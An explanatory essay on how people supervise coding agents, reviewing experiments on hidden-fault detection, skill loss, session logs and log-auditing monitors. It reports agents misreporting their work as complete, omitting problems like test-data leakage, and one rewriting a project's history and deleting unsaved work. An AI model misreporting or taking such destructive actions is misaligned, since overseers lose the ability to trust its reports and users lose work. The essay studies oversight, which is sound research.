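An employee who approves a repair and goes to lunch has handed the agent most of the decisions and all of the action. In older experiments, people who handed over that much to automation usually did better while it worked and worse when it failed, although researchers still dispute how far this holds for professionals. To test it on people who supervise agents, researchers would have to adapt the measures used in those experiments, because nobody takes over from a coding agent the way a pilot takes the controls of an aircraft.

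| Older measure | Closest equivalent with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | How often the person and the agent get the task right, and how long it takes |
| Return to manual control | How well the person finishes the work if the agent stops halfway |
| Situation awareness | Whether the person knows what the agent changed and what will follow from it |
| Failure detection | Whether the person finds a fault that the agent didn't report |

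An employee taking over from an agent is only roughly like a pilot taking over from an autopilot. The pilot may have seconds to act, but a half-repaired program stays as the agent left it, so the employee can read every change or ask another agent to finish. With agents, the more common danger is probably work that looks finished but contains a fault.

### Better results, weaker understanding

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions, while the user runs the programs. OpenHands, an agent, also edits the files, runs the code and fixes the errors it finds. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with each tool. The researchers chose tasks that existing agents hadn't solved alone.

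Participants solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of the person's own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. With the agent's working time included, the total for the agent was 27.9 minutes, so it saves time only for someone who has other work to do while waiting.

This is the routine benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts. There is also a hint of the downside, since 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. But self-reported understanding may not match actual understanding, and the experiment included no planted failure. Both tools also proposed the code, so the comparison is mostly about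 who carries out a solution, not who chooses it.

### Who finds a hidden fault?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a planted mistake in the other four. The supplied checks caught the mistake in two of those four tasks and missed it in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

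One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. If a customer paid $50 and got $50 back, the balance should have been zero, but the program calculated $50. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. The participant had to test a refund or spot the error in the code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with an available result (39%). The researchers traced how far participants got with each fault.

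| What the participant did | Hidden-fault tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 without a targeted test |

Few participants accepted the agent's work without checking it. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. In 23 tasks, people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five, they had evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

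They also seldom knew they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of the 17 working developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a similar shortcut, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Knowledge of the work seems to have helped more than experience with agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

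A visible failure may have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it does little more than justify a larger experiment.

The 39% also depends on the faults tested. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the refund task and 8% in the hardest one. Most importantly, nobody did the same tasks by hand or with an assistant that only gave advice, and people also overlook faults in code they wrote themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore showed that supervisors can miss many faults while feeling confident, but not that the agent made them miss more than they otherwise would have.

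### What real sessions can show

Records of ordinary work avoid artificial tasks, but researchers can't control who does what. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept.

In the sessions with Claude Code, these developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask them a question in only about 3%. They objected at a similar rate whether the agent wrote some of the code or nearly all of it, which is evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention once an agent does everything.

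But an objection shows only that someone noticed a problem. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 where the person and the agent shared the writing and 0.12 where the person wrote all of it. Developers who delegated nearly everything also kept more of the agent's code (65% compared with 56%).

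Less checking or different kinds of work could explain both differences. Someone building a quick website, for example, may delegate more and also write the kind of code in which such weaknesses are common. Baumann and colleagues likewise note that the code developers kept may have been better or just less closely checked. Nobody assigned the developers to a way of working, so the records can't distinguish between these explanations.

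*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when developers objected. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the results aren't independent of the SWE-chat analysis. A language model identified 16,118 cases in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. In 22.6% of them, the agent misreported its own work, for example by announcing that a feature worked when it didn't.

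By design, this method finds only faults that someone complained about, so it can't measure how many problems developers miss. It does provide good evidence about what happens after a developer notices a problem.

### Losing the assistant without warning

The experiments that come closest to testing a return to manual control use chat assistants, which answer questions but don't carry out the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chat assistant for a series of fraction problems and then took it away without warning.

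In the first experiment, people whose assistant was taken away solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had never had it solved 74%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment instead screened people with an unaided test at the start. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap was much smaller, at 71% compared with 77%, but still statistically significant.

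Those who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst (65%), while those who had asked for hints or explanations did about as well as the people without an assistant (76%). Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

This is a fair analogue of automation that stops, because the removal was sudden. But each fraction problem was new, so nobody had to finish work a machine had left half done. Someone who takes over from an agent first has to work out what it changed, which may be the hardest part.

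In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people understand code they produced with AI help. They randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

Developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. On the 27-point quiz, the group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

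How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered here. Four developers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to establish which habit works best. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because people write fewer and shorter requests to them. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

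### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the very abilities that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare occasions when it can't cope. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who delegate work get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning conclusions, so these skills decline.
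2. As a result, they rely on shortcuts and miss errors.
3. A system that seldom needs help also leaves its supervisor less aware of what is going on, and so least prepared for the rare serious failure.
4. Developers use people's approvals to train the next models, which then learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

If this is right, adding a human supervisor is a safeguard that gets weaker the longer a company relies on it.

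The first step has the least evidence from studies of agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older automation and on studies of people who used language models for other work, such as writing essays. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is a good test of whether people fail to gain a skill, but it doesn't test whether they lose one they already have. A developer who has fixed programs for 15 years may keep that ability through a year of delegating. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment did feel that their coding was getting rusty, but this is one person's impression.

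Their experiment also gives a small reason to doubt that supervising agents quickly wears down people's judgement, because frequent users found at least as many faults as occasional ones. The evidence is weak, since there were only 36 participants, they rated their own experience, and the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

Data from agents best support the second step. People miss faults and trust passing tests. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, people refused fewer of the commands late in a long session. But skilled people also take shortcuts when they are tired or in a hurry. The remedy depends on the cause, because a break restores attention but not a lost skill.

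The third step rests mainly on the analogy with aviation and other older automation. The drop from 12 of 24 faults to 1 of 11 after a single success is consistent with it, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only six people.

The fourth step is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues base partly on evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Tang and colleagues found that misreported work made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, as one would expect if training rewarded agents for sounding successful. They suggest that training may reward correct code and responses that present the work as complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. But complaints overall became less frequent over the same period, and the session records can't show whether people's approvals contributed to the misreporting.

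Usage records alone cannot settle the first step. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they show people using skills they already have, but seldom show whether people are forming new ones. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, calls for studies that follow people over time, including experienced developers who may be losing skills.

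Some developers say they have gained abilities rather than lost them. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI. These are self-reports, as are the accounts of developers who say they are getting worse, and people can be wrong about either.

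Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that are worth trying even if only part of their argument holds. A company could have people do some of the work without AI, or have them write down their own view before they see the agent's. It could also plant known errors in an agent's work and check whether the supervisor finds them.

Dissanayake and colleagues came close to testing planted errors. After the first three tasks, they showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of the participants' checks turned up the fault in the second round, though they didn't check more often. The result shows that supervisors can get better at finding faults, at least over an afternoon, but it doesn't prove that planted errors would help in ordinary work, because participants may just have learned what kind of trick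 to expect.

### When a retry is enough

A supervisor of agents often doesn't need to take over. Tang and colleagues could see a problem resolved in only 1,504 of their cases, about 9% of the total, and the records don't show how the rest ended. In 91% of those 1,504 cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in under 6% the developer took over. Developers probably took over more often than that, because a developer who quietly corrects a line in an editor leaves no trace in the conversation.

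If this pattern is typical, people who supervise agents have less need than pilots to be able to finish the work by hand, and more need to notice errors. The employee can tell an agent to try again without remembering how to convert a date, but must first notice that the dates are wrong.

Most of the damage was also easy to undo. Only 11 of the 16,118 cases involved damage that was hard to reverse. That count is uncertain because the language model that graded severity agreed with experts in just 64% of a checked sample, but even several times as many would be a small share of the cases. Several of the 11 were serious, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved there. Five of them affected something outside the project, where an undo button is least likely to help.

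Agents can also explain and test their own work, which older automation seldom did. A supervisor who asks "what did you change, and why?" may learn in a minute what would take an hour to find by reading. But the answer comes from the system being checked, and misreported work was a common complaint. A test is more useful if the supervisor specifies what it should cover, as the participants who thought of refunds did.

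Supervisors would be better off with evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this. Ordinary software sorts a session's log into requests, actions and responses, and links each item to the original record. A second language model then reads the result and picks out decisions that a person should verify.

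They tested the tool on 500 small code changes that altered what a program did without failing any existing test. In one, a scoring rule accepted similar answers when it should have required exact ones. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for explaining what the change meant stayed at 0.60.

In five demonstrations on research tasks, the tool led the coding agent Codex to disclose problems it had otherwise left out. In one, test data had got into a model's training data, which made the results look better than they were. The demonstrations were chosen cases, and Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors, not human supervisors. It is still unknown whether people would read the evidence and interpret it correctly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, nine of the hidden faults remained even though the participant had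 produced the evidence, and in five of those cases the participant didn't recognise what the evidence showed.

Agents may be worth using even if their supervisors miss more faults. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent saved 12.6 minutes of a person's time for each correct solution. If a missed fault takes ten hours to find and repair later, the agent saves time overall as long as it causes fewer than one additional missed fault in about 48 tasks. If the fault takes 100 hours, the limit is one in 476. That tradeoff looks worthwhile for a report that someone can correct the next day. For a program that doses patients, hours of repair work don't measure the harm a missed fault could do.

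### The missing comparison

That calculation still lacks a measured rate. Chen and colleagues varied the automation without planting any failures, while Dissanayake and colleagues planted failures but kept the automation the same. To measure the harm of letting an agent decide as well as analyse, an experiment would have to plant failures and vary only who makes the decision.

The nightly job would work as a task. Every participant would get the same diagnosis from the agent. One group would choose the repair themselves, and the agent would choose it for the other group. The agent would carry out the repair in both groups, so any difference between the groups would come from who chose the repair.

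After perhaps ten normal jobs, participants would receive a wrong diagnosis without warning. The error has to be in the diagnosis because both groups receive one, while only one group has the agent choose the repair. The experimenters would record who noticed the error, and then ask participants what the agent had changed. To measure how people return to manual control, they could give other participants a correct diagnosis and have the agent stop halfway through the repair.

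Each participant could face only one unexpected failure, because people are on their guard after the first, and this makes the experiment expensive. If 50% of the people who choose the repair themselves notice the wrong diagnosis, and 30% of the others do, the experimenters would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The participants would have to include experienced developers working on programs they know, or the results would reopen the dispute over whether findings from students apply to professionals. A single session could measure only attention and understanding. To find out whether supervisors lose skills, the experimenters would have to test the same people again after months of letting agents decide, and compare them with a similar group who had kept making the decisions themselves.
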